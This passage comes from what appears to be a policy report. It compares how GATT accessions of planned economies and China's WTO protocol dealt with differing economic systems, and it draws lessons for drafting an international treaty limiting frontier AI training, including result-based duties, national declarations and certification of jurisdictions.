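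In return, Poland received most-favoured-nation treatment, but members could keep quotas that discriminated against its goods. They had to relax these quotas gradually and could not make them more discriminatory. The protocol set no final date for ending them. Members were to consider one at the third annual consultation and at each later one until they agreed. About ten years after joining, Poland complained that it had met its commitments while some partners still refused to fix a date. A history of the negotiations, *Polish Relations with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the result "second-class membership".

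### Romania and Hungary

Romania negotiated a much weaker promise in 1971. In Tractatenblad's *Protocol inzake de toetreding van de Socialistische Republiek Roemenië* (1972), Romania "firmly intends" to increase its imports from GATT members at least as fast as total imports grow in its five-year plans. If a plan raised total imports by 8 per cent a year, imports from members also had to grow by at least 8 per cent. But Romania wrote its own plans, and a plan with no import growth would have required no growth in imports from members. The promise mainly protected members from losing their share of Romania's imports to other suppliers, such as the Soviet Union.

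Romania obtained better terms than Poland in other ways. Consultations took place every two years, though any member could ask for an extra one. Members aimed to remove their discriminatory quotas before the end of 1974. If a few remained "for exceptional reasons", a working party would examine them.

Hungary joined in 1973 with tariff concessions and no import target. Its economic reforms of 1968 had given markets a larger role, and its delegates argued that tariffs were now its main form of trade protection. Some members had doubts, but they accepted the argument and negotiated a schedule of about 1,000 concessions, according to the minutes of the GATT Council. Hungary also promised that its trade agreements with other communist countries would not harm GATT members' interests.

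Hungary's case shows that the members treated communist states differently from one another. They asked whether a tariff would affect imports, which is a narrower question and easier to answer than whether a country has a market economy. Answering it still required judgement, because Hungary's government kept a good deal of control over the economy.

| Country | Full member since | Main promise on imports | Special review | Removal of discriminatory quotas |
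|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 1948 | Ordinary tariff schedule | None | No special terms |
| Yugoslavia | 1966 | Ordinary tariff concessions | None | No special terms |
| Poland | 1967 | 7 per cent growth a year | Every year | No final date |
| Romania | 1971 | Growth at least as fast as total imports in its plans | Every two years | Aim of end of 1974 |
| Hungary | 1973 | Tariff concessions | Every two years | Aim of end of 1974 |

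### Safeguards and suspension

The existing members also wanted protection against a sudden flood of cheap goods from state companies. The protocols of Poland, Romania and Hungary each included a safeguard clause that allowed a member to restrict imports from that country alone. Under the Polish clause, a member whose producers suffered or faced serious injury first asked Poland for talks. If Poland agreed there was a problem, it had to limit its exports or act in some other way, such as changing its prices. If the two sides disagreed, the members as a group could investigate and make recommendations.

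If there was still no agreement, the importing country could restrict the Polish product for as long as necessary. Poland could then withdraw trade benefits of about the same value. In an emergency, the importing country could act first and consult immediately afterwards. Romania and Hungary, unlike Poland, could use their own safeguard clauses against imports from members.

Under this clause, the importing country only had to show harm to its own producers, for which it could use its own evidence. It did not have to work out what a Polish product would have cost in a free market, which was the problem with dumping rules.

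A broader clause let either side suspend its obligations without a court or panel first finding a breach. Under the Tractatenblad text of Poland's protocol, a member dissatisfied with Polish trade could ask for consultations. If it was still dissatisfied afterward, it could suspend whatever concessions or obligations it considered necessary. It then had to inform the other members, who would hold further talks if asked. If those talks also failed, Poland could suspend its own obligations to an equivalent extent. Poland could also start the process itself. Romania's protocol contained nearly the same clause.

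The United States could also avoid obligations to new members under Article XXXV of the GATT, which let a member refuse to apply the agreement to a newcomer with which it had not negotiated tariffs. American law at the time did not allow normal tariff treatment for Romania or Hungary. The United States supported their entry but used Article XXXV against both, and later gave them most-favoured-nation treatment under separate agreements, as GAO recounts. A two-thirds majority could therefore admit a country without forcing a reluctant member to trade with it on GATT terms.

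### Did the promises work?

US officials told GAO that Poland and Romania had generally failed to keep their import promises, because of economic trouble at home and a shortage of Western currency. Romania reported better results, though even by its own account its imports fell when money was short. It told a GATT working party in 1980 that its trade with members had grown by 84 per cent in 1976–79. In 1985 it told another that its imports from members had risen until 1980, fallen in 1981–83, and then recovered by 23.2 per cent in 1984.

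Western members were also slow to meet their commitments. They kept discriminatory quotas against Hungary and Romania past the 1974 target for removing them. At a GATT review of Hungary's trade, one speaker warned that failure to meet the protocol's obligations might cast doubt on the protocol itself. The European Community agreed to remove its last quotas on Hungarian goods only in 1988, and those on Polish goods only in 1989.

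The four newcomers probably exported more because they joined the GATT. Cokic used the countries' statistical yearbooks to compare their exports to each trading partner between 1960 and 1980, with 5,784 observations. The regression estimates how exports changed when both countries belonged to the GATT. It controls for the exporter's income per person and for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance. Some versions also control for membership in the Soviet-led trade bloc and the International Monetary Fund.

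Cokic finds that shared GATT membership was associated with 48–56 per cent higher exports. The regression uses logarithms, so its coefficients have to be converted to percentages. The most complete version gives a coefficient of 0.4391, which corresponds to exports about 55 per cent higher (e^0.4391 − 1 ≈ 0.55).

This figure is less reliable than it looks. When Cokic leaves out income per person, the estimated increase jumps to 972 per cent, which he calls implausible. One likely reason is that exports, measured in current prices, grew by a factor of between 8.9 and 17.5 over the period. The published equation has no separate term for each year, so income per person has to account for much of the general growth and inflation, and any part it misses may look like an effect of the GATT. East–West relations also improved in these years, which could have increased trade independently of the GATT.

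The data are also flawed because the governments used several exchange rates at once, and Cokic had to rely on the official ones. Prices in trade between communist countries were artificial as well. Cokic regards his results as a lower limit on the benefits of joining, partly because he could not study individual types of goods. But the result depends so heavily on one control variable that the true effect on exports could be smaller than he estimates.

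The gains in living standards were small. Cokic estimates them from the change in the share of consumption that a country produces itself and from how strongly its trade responds to costs (the trade elasticity). Hungary's domestic share fell by about 2.3 per cent, which implies a gain of 2.3 per cent if the elasticity is 1 but only 0.5 per cent if it is 5. With elasticities estimated for Hungary and Romania, Hungary's gain is 0.8 to 3.2 per cent in Cokic's table but 0.5 to 1.1 per cent in the text. In the table, the gains for Romania and Yugoslavia are roughly half a per cent or less.

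Poland gained almost nothing by this measure. Cokic attributes this to the most-favoured-nation treatment that several Western countries already gave Poland before it joined. The United States, for example, had granted it in 1960.

These estimates measure the communist countries' exports, not their imports, so they do not test whether the import promises worked. Cokic reports a consensus among legal scholars that these countries benefited from lower Western tariffs without fully following the rules. He also cites the historian Wanda Jarząbek, who found that European governments did not retaliate when Poland stopped meeting its import target.

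### The American suspension of 1982

In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law to crush the independent trade union Solidarity. In October 1982 the United States suspended Poland's most-favoured-nation status, saying that Poland had not fulfilled its import commitment, but the State Department later told GAO that martial law had driven the decision.

Poland objected in the GATT Council that the suspension was politically motivated, and the United States replied that the protocol allowed it. Both claims were probably right. Poland had missed its targets, and the protocol let a dissatisfied member suspend its obligations after consultations. But other members had tolerated the shortfall, and American officials acted on it only when they had a political reason to punish Poland. The United States restored Poland's status in 1987.

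The episode shows that when a country is given a target it is likely to miss, its partners may ignore the failure for years and then use it as a legal excuse in an unrelated dispute. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by requiring an independent finding of a breach before any party suspends its obligations. However, the United States and China might refuse to accept such a finding. The negotiators of Poland's protocol avoided that problem by leaving the decision to each government.

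### Why this suited small economies

The GATT's members could be generous because little trade was at stake. According to Cokic, well under 10 per cent of Western countries' imports came from the planned economies. If Poland bought too few Western machines, some exporters lost sales, but the trading system kept working. Western governments also had a political reason to be patient, since they hoped trade would increase their influence in Eastern Europe.

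Once its economy changed, Poland introduced a customs tariff in January 1988 and then asked to replace its 7 per cent import promise with an ordinary tariff schedule. Although Poland often broke the promise, the approach succeeded in that it let the country join more than twenty years before it had a tariff to offer.

American officials did not think the approach would work for a large planned economy. When the Soviet Union became a GATT observer in 1990, a State Department official told GAO that the earlier protocols were inadequate models for it because of its economy's size and possible effect on world trade. China's entry to the WTO in 2001 required far more detailed terms.

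An AI agreement would have some of the conditions that helped the GATT. Its members would also run their industries differently and struggle to agree on labels for one another. Many governments could promise the same result by different means, just as Poland could raise its imports without a tariff. The drafters could also include a clause like Article XXXIII.

But a treaty on frontier AI could not treat the United States and China as minor exceptions, because a weak promise from either could defeat the agreement's purpose. The GATT could also offer applicants the lower tariffs that its members had negotiated over two decades, while a new AI treaty would have no established benefits to offer. Access to advanced chips might serve as an incentive, but it would matter less to a country that can make its own.

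Compliance with an AI agreement would also be harder to check. French customs can count the goods that France sends to Poland, but a company can train an AI model inside a single data centre without any other country recording it. Other governments would need inspections or indirect evidence, such as records of chip sales.

The GATT's penalties would also work badly for limits on dangerous AI training. When the United States suspended Poland's trade status, Polish exporters paid higher tariffs, and the United States could later reverse the decision. If a country breaks a training limit, raising tariffs will not erase the model's knowledge, and if other countries suspend their own limits in response, they add to the danger. An equivalent of Article XXXV, which allowed the United States to deny Hungary lower tariffs and still trade with everyone else under the GATT, would also be of little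 use. The United States could not shield itself from a dangerous Chinese model by declining to apply an AI treaty to China.

Negotiated entry is therefore more promising for countries that join after the United States and China have agreed on the main duties. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could accept special reporting rules for large data centres that its state investment funds pay for. If it failed to report one, the other members could limit its supply of advanced chips until it did.

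## When the avoided category comes back: China in the World Trade Organization

China was a founding member of the GATT in 1947, but the Nationalist government withdrew in 1950 after retreating to Taiwan. In July 1986 Beijing asked to resume China's membership. The negotiations took fifteen years and 38 working party meetings, and China became a WTO member on 11 December 2001.

GATT members admitted Poland, Romania and Hungary without deciding what a "market economy" was. China's protocol of accession uses the term and attaches legal consequences to it, but does not define it.

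### Asking the applicant to change

The WTO's founders copied the GATT's admission rule almost word for word, but members demanded much more of applicants. The GATT dealt mostly with tariffs and quotas, whereas the WTO agreements also cover subsidies, patents, services and technical standards, and a new member must accept nearly all of them as a package. Some of these commitments depend on domestic institutions. A government can hardly protect foreign patents without courts that enforce them, for example, whereas it can import more foreign goods without changing its courts.

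According to *Non-Market Economies' Accessions to the WTO*, GATT protocols contained special mechanisms to bridge the gap between economic systems, while WTO members required planned economies to convert their own systems. The article calls this requirement coercive.

China promised to enforce only trade laws it had published, and to provide impartial tribunals where companies could challenge officials' decisions. It agreed not to make foreign investors hand over technology in return for approval. It also promised that state-owned firms would buy and sell on commercial grounds alone, without government influence on how much they bought or from which country. Poland's import target had depended on that kind of influence.

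In 1998, during the talks, Blumental wrote in *"Reform" or "Opening"?* that members could either admit China with temporary exceptions and help it adjust from inside, or keep it out until it met every condition. Blumental favoured special treatment because the state sector supported more than 200 million workers, pensioners and relatives, and rapid restructuring could cause mass unemployment. The members eventually admitted China before it had finished its reforms, accepted its promise to continue them, and kept special defences against its exports in the meantime.

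### How importers calculate dumping

The most disputed of these defences concerned dumping. Investigators in an importing country compare the export price of a product with its "normal value", which is usually the price in the exporter's home market. If the export price is lower and this harms local producers, the importing country may charge an extra duty up to the dumping margin:

dumping margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price

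Suppose a Chinese company sells a bicycle for 80 dollars at home and 90 dollars abroad. By this comparison, it is not dumping. But investigators may consider the home price unreliable because the company buys steel from a state mill and borrows from a state bank. They then base the normal value on another country's prices. If a similar bicycle sells for 120 dollars in India, the margin is (120 − 90) ÷ 90, or about 33 per cent. If they choose a country where it sells for 100 dollars, the margin is only 11 per cent. American investigators usually calculate the normal value by adding up the steel, labour and electricity used to make the bicycle, each valued at another country's prices.

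Under this method, the exporter cannot know in advance which country the investigators will choose, so it cannot be sure of avoiding a duty by raising its price.

### A description instead of a label

The GATT's only reference to state-controlled economies is a note to its article on dumping, Article VI. Czechoslovakia had proposed amending the article, and in 1955 the members adopted the note instead. It applies to a country that has "a complete or substantially complete monopoly of its trade" and whose state fixes all domestic prices. In such cases, importing countries may find that a strict comparison with domestic prices is not always appropriate, but the note does not specify an alternative.

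The drafters of the note described two facts that outsiders could check, without needing the term "market economy", and the description could apply to any country. Polouektov (2002), in *"The Non-Market Economy" Issue in International Trade*, a report for the UN's trade and development body, finds it hard to see why Czechoslovakia raised the matter. The earliest American dumping case he could trace against a planned economy concerned Czechoslovak bicycles and came only in 1960.

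Members soon applied the description to countries that did not fully fit it. *European Union*, a legal paper from the US trade representative's office, recounts that Romania fixed only some of its prices by law when it joined in 1971, but the working party recorded that the note would apply anyway. Several governments also wrote the looser concept of a "non-market economy" into their own laws. Polouektov objects that they replaced a clearly worded special case with a subjective one.

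By 2001 China probably no longer fit the note's description, since its delegates could tell the working party that markets set the prices of most products. Importers that wanted to keep disregarding Chinese prices therefore had good reason to ask for a separate clause allowing this.

### Section 15, step by step

They obtained it in Section 15 of the protocol, part of the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001). Section 15(a) let an importing country use Chinese prices or costs, or use a method "not based on a strict comparison" with them.

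The choice depended on what the Chinese producers could prove. Under 15(a)(i), if they could "clearly show" that market economy conditions prevailed in their industry, the importing member had to use Chinese prices or costs. Under 15(a)(ii), if they could not, the importing member could use another method. A bicycle company therefore had to show that market economy conditions prevailed across the whole bicycle industry, and investigators could reject its prices without proving anything themselves.

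Section 15(d) provided several ways to end all or part of 15(a). China could end all of it for a particular importer by establishing under that country's law that China was a market economy, provided the law had contained criteria for this when China joined. It could end 15(a) for a single industry in a similar way. Each importer thus wrote the criteria and judged whether China met them, although its own industries would face more competition if China did. 15(a)(ii) would "in any event" expire fifteen years after accession.

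| Provision | What it lets or makes an importer do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of 15(a) | Use Chinese prices or another method | No fixed date |
| 15(a)(i) | Use Chinese prices if producers prove market conditions | No fixed date |
| 15(a)(ii) | Use another method if producers cannot prove them | 11 December 2016 |
| 15(b) | Measure Chinese subsidies against foreign benchmarks if Chinese ones are unsuitable | No fixed date |
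| Section 16 | Restrict surges of particular Chinese goods | 11 December 2013 |

*China and the World Trade Organisation* (Mavroidis and Sapir 2019) traces the fifteen years to a November 1999 agreement between the United States and China. Some influential Americans thought fifteen years was a realistic time for China to become a full market economy. If it had, nobody would have needed to define "market economy". The drafters made 15(a)(ii) expire even if China had not changed, but they did not specify what importing members should do after that.

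### What lapsed in December 2016

China believed it had negotiated an end to the special treatment. It read 15(a)(ii) as the legal basis for rejecting Chinese prices, and thought that without it importing members had to calculate dumping as they would for any other member. *China's Long Road to Market Economy Status* (Telep and Lutz, 2018) reports that the United States and the European Union still continued to treat China as a non-market economy.

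The United States argues that only a rule about evidence expired. USTR points out that the drafters ended "the provisions of subparagraph (a)(ii)" and left the opening of 15(a), with its two options, in place. On this reading, Chinese producers no longer had to prove that market conditions prevailed in their industry, but investigators could still reject Chinese prices if they had evidence that those conditions were absent. USTR also argues that this power comes from Article VI of the GATT, not Section 15. Article VI calls for a "comparable price, in the ordinary course of trade", which USTR takes to mean a price set by a market.

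The WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, had made remarks that favoured China. In a 2011 case about European duties on Chinese fasteners, it wrote that all of 15(a) would expire in 2016. It had also described the 1955 note as the legal basis for using other countries' prices, which would make little sense if Article VI already allowed this everywhere. USTR replies that the judges were not asked to decide either question in those cases.

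Neither reading fits the text well. If importers always have to use Chinese prices after 2016, 15(a)(i) has no purpose, because it requires them to do so only when producers have proved their case. If importers may go on almost as before, it is hard to see why China would have bargained for an expiry date. Mavroidis and Sapir take a middle view, that importers may still treat China as a non-market economy but must now show why. This is probably the best reading, because it gives both the expiry and the surviving words an effect. But investigators cannot prove that a country lacks market conditions without defining them. By 2017, when *All Parts Should Have Meaning* appeared, lawyers had argued for almost six years over the effect of one sentence.

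### China's case against the European Union

China asked for consultations with the European Union on 12 December 2016, the day after Section 15(a)(ii) of its accession protocol expired. The case, DS516, concerned the European rules for calculating normal value in non-market economies. According to the case record reproduced in antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS516* (2016), WTO members set up a panel to hear the case on 3 April 2017. China made a similar complaint against the United States but never took it to a panel.

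In June 2019 the panel suspended its work at China's request. Press reports suggested that a confidential draft had gone against China. Under WTO rules, a panel loses its authority if its work stops for more than twelve months, and this one lapsed on 15 June 2020 without publishing a ruling. WTO members therefore still have no decision on what Section 15 means. Because a complainant can suspend a case it expects to lose, treaty drafters cannot count on a court to supply a definition they have left out.

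In December 2017, during the case, the European Union changed its law so that its investigators no longer relied on a list of non-market economies when examining goods from WTO members. They may now disregard domestic prices in any country where state intervention causes "significant distortions". The new test does not refer to any particular country or economic system, though the European Commission's first report on such distortions was about China.

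A ruling in another case casts some doubt on the argument that the general dumping rules had always allowed importers to replace distorted costs. On 24 July 2020, less than six weeks after DS516 lapsed, a WTO panel found that the European Union had broken the rules when it adjusted Russian producers' costs, according to Agence Europe's *EU anti-dumping duties criticised in dispute with Russia*. Section 15 applies only to China, so it was not part of that case.

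### Is a state-owned firm a "public body"?

WTO members may also impose duties to offset foreign subsidies, and the argument there was about who counts as the state. The WTO's subsidies agreement says a subsidy requires a financial contribution by a government or "any public body". Suppose a state-owned mill sells cheap steel to a private pipe maker. The cheap steel can count as a subsidy if the mill is a public body. Otherwise, the importing country has to show that the government acted through the mill, which takes much more evidence.

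China's protocol contains a special rule on state-owned firms. Normally a country can act only against a subsidy that is "specific" to certain companies or industries. *Import Related Issues*, a US Commerce Department text, explains that subsidies going predominantly to Chinese state-owned firms count as specific, even if those firms belong to many industries. The negotiators had covered state firms that receive subsidies, but had not settled whether a state firm could itself give one.

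The United States treated state ownership as enough to make a firm a public body. China challenged the resulting duties in two cases, DS379 and DS437, and the WTO's judges rejected this approach in both. The Appellate Body required evidence that a firm had or exercised governmental authority. American officials then began to distinguish between firms that the state owned fully, partly or not at all, and considered more factors when the state's share was smaller. A later panel accepted the new approach, and the Appellate Body upheld its finding in July 2019.

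Mavroidis and Sapir think both sides were wrong from the start. The United States did not check whether a given state firm behaved like a private one. The judges should have asked why a government would own a company if the market would have produced the same result without state ownership. The dispute contributed to a much larger American campaign against the Appellate Body, which stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

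An AI treaty that restricted what "governments" may train would raise the same problem. Members would disagree about whether a private laboratory that runs on state computers or takes orders from a ministry counts as part of the government. Procurement agreements avoid the question by naming the bodies they cover.

### Writing down the unwritten understanding

Mavroidis and Sapir blame these disputes on assumptions that the GATT's mainly American and British drafters never wrote down: that members would enforce contracts and property rights, that governments would not cancel out a trade concession by secretly favouring local firms, and that investment would become freer. Mavroidis and Sapir call these assumptions the "liberal understanding".

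The assumption that GATT members had market economies could remain unwritten as long as every important trading country accepted it. Poland and Romania did not, but they traded too little to matter. Japan was larger, and when it joined in 1955, 14 of the 33 existing members refused to apply the GATT to it. But Japan had reliable courts and protected private property, and in 1964 it joined the OECD. China was the first newcomer that was both large and socialist. When it joined in 2001, its economy was 43 per cent the size of the American one, adjusted for differences in prices, while Japan's had been 12 per cent in 1955.

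China's record in WTO disputes suggests that precise wording helps. By June 2019 other members had brought 43 complaints against China, and judges had decided 19 of them. China lost all 19 and complied each time, by Mavroidis and Sapir's count. Some of these cases concerned limits on export taxes, which the protocol set out clearly. None concerned state-owned firms or forced technology transfer. No member had brought a case on China's promise not to influence its state firms' purchases. Evidence of informal pressure is hard to obtain, and foreign companies may have kept quiet to protect their business in China.

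Mavroidis and Sapir therefore propose new rules for all WTO members. State firms would have to act on commercial considerations even if they treated all foreign suppliers alike. The GATT already has a rule on this for state trading companies, but WTO judges have read it as little more than a ban on discrimination. One model for the proposal is the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, which makes commercial behaviour a separate duty and also forbids governments to force investors to hand over technology. Another is the European Union's trade agreement with Vietnam, which lets each side choose its own system of state ownership but requires state firms to behave commercially when they do business.

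Critics object that such wording would have singled China out. Pan Rui, who gives a Chinese view of the accession, argues that its terms were already discriminatory and broke the WTO's principle of equal treatment. Mavroidis and Sapir also ask what could have justified imposing obligations on China that no other country had accepted, and they think this difficulty is one reason the protocol demanded too little. Rules that applied to every member would answer the charge of discrimination.

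But requiring every member to have a liberal economy might have kept other countries out. India and Brazil were founding members of the GATT and ran heavily interventionist economies until the 1990s. Either might have refused to sign the 1947 text or insisted on an exemption if it had included such a requirement. China could now refuse new rules too. Mavroidis and Sapir admit that whether it would consent is a difficult question, and offer little more than their belief that China values the trading system enough to negotiate.

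Vietnam and China provide some better evidence that explicit rules need not keep socialist countries out. Vietnam, a one-party communist state, accepted the rules of both model agreements, and China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021. Applying commits a country to little, and Vietnam had less power to refuse such rules than China has. Still, both governments seem more willing to discuss how state firms behave than whether their economies are the right type.

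### What postponing the definition bought and cost

Leaving "market economy" undefined let China join the WTO years earlier than it would have if members had first sought an agreed definition. China rose from the world's sixth-largest exporter of goods in 2001 to the largest by 2009, and Mavroidis and Sapir regard its accession as a decisive factor in that rise. Importing countries gained fifteen years in which they could easily impose high anti-dumping duties. The vague expiry clause probably helped too, since each side could read it in its own favour and defend the deal at home.

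The harm from the missing definition came later and was greater because China had grown. China's economy expanded about fivefold between 2001 and 2016, so Western governments had much more to lose by accepting Chinese prices, and China was much better able to resist a new bargain. In 2018 the United States bypassed WTO procedures and announced extra tariffs on about half of its imports from China. The missing definition was only one cause of that trade war, along with technology and military rivalry, but it left the WTO without an agreed way to deal with one of the main complaints.

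Postponement works well when the disagreement is likely to disappear. Poland and Hungary became market economies, so the old arguments about their systems stopped mattering. There is little reason to expect the Chinese and American ways of governing AI to converge by any particular date. If an AI treaty gave inspectors extra powers over "state-directed" developers for ten years, its drafters should assume that the parties will still disagree in year eleven about what "state-directed" means.

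Governments would therefore need to specify what happens after the ten years and who decides whether a developer is still state-directed. If the extra inspections end automatically, the inspected state can wait for them to expire. If ending them requires every party's agreement, its rivals can prolong them indefinitely. Either rule would favour one side, but governments would know which side before they signed. Section 15 lets each party apply its own national definition, which they should also avoid. The stakes would be higher than in a dispute over dumping duties, which makes some bicycles more expensive. If two countries applied different meanings of "superintelligence" to a ban on building it, a developer in one could lawfully train a system that the other had joined the treaty to prevent.

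## Duties that both state-directed and market-based systems can carry out

A treaty binds governments, but companies build most advanced AI. Under international law, a state is responsible for its organs, for bodies that exercise its authority, and for anyone who acts on its instructions or under its control. It is not usually responsible for a private company that acts on its own initiative. A treaty that only forbade governments to train a certain kind of model would therefore bind a ministry's laboratory but not a private one. It would also revive the argument at the WTO over which firms count as part of the state.

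Drafters can make each government responsible for what happens on its territory, whoever does it, but they must still decide how far to prescribe the method. A requirement to pass a statute, set up a regulator and fine offenders would not suit a country that governs its companies by ministerial order. If the treaty leaves the method entirely open, governments may claim to comply while doing very little.

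### Requiring a result

When the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated over space in the 1960s, Soviet diplomats wanted only states to operate there, while the Americans wanted to allow private companies too. In Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they agreed that a state is responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, so they did not have to define a state enterprise. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The Soviet government could comply by running every launch itself, and the US government complies by licensing companies such as SpaceX.

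A similar clause for AI might read: "Each party shall ensure that no one on its territory trains a model above the agreed limit." A government could comply through a statute, a licence or an informal instruction to the developer. If it failed to comply, it could not blame its parliament or courts, because the Vienna Convention bars states from using their internal law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

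The weakness of such a duty is that other parties may learn nothing until something goes wrong. When the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 fell on northern Canada in 1978, its owner was known, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. A forbidden training run leaves no debris to show who was responsible, and compensation would not undo the release of a dangerous model.

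The Outer Space Treaty does not specify which state is the "appropriate" one to supervise a company when several are involved. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, each government could leave supervision to the other. An AI treaty could make both responsible, the UAE because the data centre is on its territory and the United States because the developer has its headquarters there.

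Governments dislike guaranteeing outcomes they cannot fully control, so they tend to use weaker wording for such duties. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires "measures to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with human rights. Article 5 requires only "measures that seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. The weaker wording does limited harm in a human rights treaty, because the parties already have firmer duties under older treaties. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes those older duties as obligations "of result", which leave the means to each state. A frontier AI treaty with similarly weak wording would lack this support, because no older treaty limits the training of frontier models.

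### Letting each government choose its means

The Council of Europe's convention gives governments more freedom in how they regulate private companies than in how they regulate their own agencies. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs a welfare system under contract. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's own principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

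According to the explanatory report, the other measures need not include new legislation and may be administrative or voluntary. A market-minded government could probably point to promises by its leading companies, as long as the promises dealt with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A more state-directed government could point to instructions from a ministry. Both kinds of government can therefore carry out the duty, but they may do very different things to meet it.

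GPPi interviewed seven people about the convention, most of whom had taken part in the negotiations. It traces the wording to a dispute between the United States and the European Commission. The Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default, with states free to opt out. American negotiators wanted it to cover only the public sector unless a state chose to include companies. Congress had not decided how to regulate private AI, so the Biden administration could promise only what existing law let it deliver. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom sided with the United States.

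The Commission could concede because companies in the European Union would have to obey the AI Act anyway. Many of the Union's member states also cared more about wide membership than about a demanding text. The outcome lets parties choose their means, as the Americans wanted, and includes the compulsory declaration that the Commission wanted. GPPi calls this an opt-in, which slightly overstates parties' freedom, because a party that does not opt in must still address the risks.

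It was the American negotiators who wanted the convention to cover national security, so that a government such as China's could not join while exempting its security services. European governments were excluding national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. EU Monitor notes that the Union's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. The United States accepted the exemption on the understanding that exempt activities respect international law and the state's democratic processes.

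In both disputes, negotiators tried to keep the treaty within their own domestic law. The Americans, who regulate AI companies less, wanted the stricter rule on security, and the Europeans wanted the exemption. To predict which duties a state will accept, drafters should therefore look more at its government's existing powers than at its general attitude to markets.

The compromises made the convention much less precise. Meyer, in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, calls "national security interests" a particularly elastic phrase, since a state might use it to justify almost anything, even tariffs on steel. The explanatory report narrows the national security exemption a little. The convention normally still covers ordinary policing, as well as systems with both civilian and security uses when the intended use is civilian. But the exemption applies regardless of who does the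 work, so a private laboratory's project for an intelligence agency can fall outside the convention.

The convention also excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a frontier model and keeps it in the laboratory would often be outside the convention for that reason alone.

By mid-2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed only three declarations about private actors. Norway and the European Union said they will apply the convention's principles and obligations to these actors. Only the Union named the law it relies on, in wording that appeared a year earlier in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025). Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" but did not name any.

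Once Norway ratifies the Council of Europe's AI convention, it will have to ensure that a job applicant rejected by a private employer's AI system can find out enough to challenge the decision, if the applicant's rights are seriously at stake. A Ukrainian applicant might get the same right or only an employers' code of conduct, and it is unclear from Ukraine's declaration which would apply. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention does not cover public and private actors equally.

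Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a binding treaty in form but has so far served mainly to show governments' positions. That is partly because the convention is not yet in force, but ratification alone would not settle what Ukraine has promised.

Drafters could let each government choose its means and still get more precision by asking for a fuller declaration. Each government would name the law or order it relies on, the authority that applies it and the penalty for disobeying. The convention requires parties to report within two years of joining and periodically after that, but Meyer points out that there is no common template, so each government decides much of the content.

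### Listing the bodies a treaty covers

The WTO's Government Procurement Agreement opens government purchases to foreign bidders, so its members need to know which buyers count as part of the government. They never agreed on a definition. *The Definition of ‘Covered Entities’ under the GPA* (Lian, 2024) describes how each party instead lists its own bodies in schedules, with one annex for central government bodies, another for regional and local ones, and a third for "other entities", mostly state-owned firms and utilities. If a railway company is on the list, the agreement's rules apply to its larger contracts, and nobody has to decide whether it is part of the state.

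The lists let countries with different economies reach an agreement, but negotiating them is slow because governments trade access to one body at a time. The European Union covers its utilities broadly but withholds port and airport contracts from American bidders, and electricity companies' contracts from Japanese and Korean ones, until those countries offer comparable access. China applied to join in 2007. After its fifth offer, the European Union and the United States still thought it had left out too many state-owned firms and local governments. China made a sixth offer in October 2019.

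Taking a body off a list can be slower still. A party may remove a body once the government no longer controls or influences its purchases, but the agreement has no test for this, and other parties can object. Japan took 13 years to remove three railway companies. Negotiators who avoided defining government control when they drew up the lists therefore have to argue about it when a party wants to remove a body. Lian warns that governments expecting this trouble will list fewer bodies.

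A schedule can also mislead the other parties about what they have obtained. In a dispute over contracts for South Korea's new airport at Incheon, the United States argued that Korea's schedule covered the authority building the airport, but a WTO panel disagreed in 2000.

An AI treaty's limits should apply to everyone on a party's territory, whether or not the treaty lists them. A treaty could list Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot without deciding which of them the state directs, but the list would soon be out of date, because a listed developer could move a project to a new subsidiary and a ministry could open its own laboratory. If the limits covered only listed developers, an omitted laboratory could lawfully train the model that the treaty was supposed to prevent. That is more serious than an omission from a procurement agreement, where foreign firms lose some contracts if a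 railway company is left out. A list is more useful for deciding whom inspectors visit regularly.

Lian would replace the procurement lists with a presumption that the agreement covers every publicly controlled body, unless its government proves that the body competes with other companies under normal market conditions. This would cover new bodies automatically. In an AI treaty, though, it would revive the argument over Section 15 of China's WTO protocol, under which Chinese producers had to prove market conditions to sceptical foreign officials. The test would also be irrelevant, because competition between developers does not make their models safer.

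### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would assess governments instead of companies. It would certify jurisdictions whose oversight of civilian AI met international standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips, and the organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

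Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico did not, so Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until September 2023. The agency had to judge only the Mexican regulator, not each airline, and the airlines had a strong reason to press their government to improve.

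Certification suits countries with different governance models because assessors check whether supervision works, regardless of who owns the developers. China has accepted this kind of assessment in finance. It joined the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the main international body against money laundering, in 2007, and its financial supervision undergoes the same evaluations as other members'.

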